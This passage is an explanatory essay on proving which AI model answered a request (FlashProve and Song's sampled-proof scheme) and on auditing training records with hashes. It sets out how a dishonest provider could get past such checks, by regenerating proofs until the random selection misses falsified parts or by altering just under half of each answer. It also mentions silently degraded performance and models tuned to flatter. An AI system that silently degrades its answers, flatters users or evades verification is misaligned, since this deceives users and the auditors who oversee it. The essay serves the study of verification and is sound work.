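Anthropic built the system, FlashProve, with outside researchers and released it in November 2026. A commitment to the model's weights takes the company 39 minutes to prepare and covers about 16 million requests. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters.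 *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

FlashProve still takes 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model normally. If a company proved one answer in every thousand, its total chip time would rise by about 7 to 9 per cent. Random checks at that rate could be enough, as long as the company had to give each answer before it knew whether anyone would ask for a proof.

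Outside evaluators would benefit because they currently can't confirm that the model they tested is the one customers use. But FlashProve doesn't prove the calculation that a commercial service normally runs. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that FlashProve uses a version of the model with whole-number arithmetic, which can give different answers from the original on long texts. An honest company might then be unable to prove that an answer came from its real model.

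Song proposes proving randomly chosen parts of the real calculation instead. The proof's contents determine which parts the company must prove, so a cheat could keep changing a detail until the selection missed every false part. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts. If half the work is false and the system checks 105 parts, each attempt has a 2⁻¹⁰⁵ chance of success, so the chance that any of 2⁶⁴ attempts succeeds is less than one in a trillion.

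Because the threshold is "half the work", a company using Song's standard settings could replace just under half the words in every answer and still pass. The check is strict enough to catch a company that secretly switches to a cheaper model, but not one that adds a compliment to each reply. Lowering the threshold to 10 per cent would make the proof take about 6.6 times as much computation.

Software around the model can also change what users get. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* discusses the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable, in which Anthropic said that the model's performance would silently get worse if a classifier detected someone using it for frontier AI development. A proof about the weights alone might not reveal this. Song would also have the company commit to its hidden system prompt, so that it couldn't change the prompt unnoticed.

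### What a proof leaves open

A developer could prove every step of its tuning and still release a model that flatters people. In the running example, the proof would show that the developer used the declared votes, order and settings. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that auditing Open-1B's training doesn't remove the model's biases. Knowing the data doesn't prove that it was harmless either, since a dataset can pass screening and still make a model misbehave.

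The developer could also tune the model for one more day after the last recorded checkpoint. To rule this out, someone has to show that the model customers use matches the final hash. Provable inference could show this, but if the proof uses a whole-number version of the model, someone must also confirm that the developer made that version from the final checkpoint. Every update would need a new record and a new proof that the deployed model matches it. When OpenAI added its click-based reward to GPT-4o, for example, a proof about the previous version would not have covered the updated one.

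Hashes are also poor evidence that a record is complete. The hash of a launch memo can show that the memo existed on a certain date and hasn't been changed since, but not that it was the only memo. Numbering the entries in a log would make deletions obvious, but wouldn't reveal events that staff never logged.

A narrow statement about the method is much easier to prove than a general one such as "we did not encourage flattery". One good candidate is that no reward depended on the model's chain of thought. The developer could commit to its scoring program, then prove that the program received only the final answers and that every score used in training came from it. Such a proof would have been useful in 2025, when Anthropic had to correct what it had told METR on this point. An inspector would need a separate proof about the reasoning in any supervised examples.

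Developers can start publishing hashes now, without waiting for better proofs. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) observed that developers could already make verifiable statements about their training data, but tended to make general claims that nobody could check, especially about fine-tuning, reward models and reinforcement learning. Hashing the annotators' guidelines, the scoring programs and the saved checkpoints would take very little effort. If the model later misbehaved, an inspector who obtained the files could at least be sure that nobody had rewritten them after the problem came to light.
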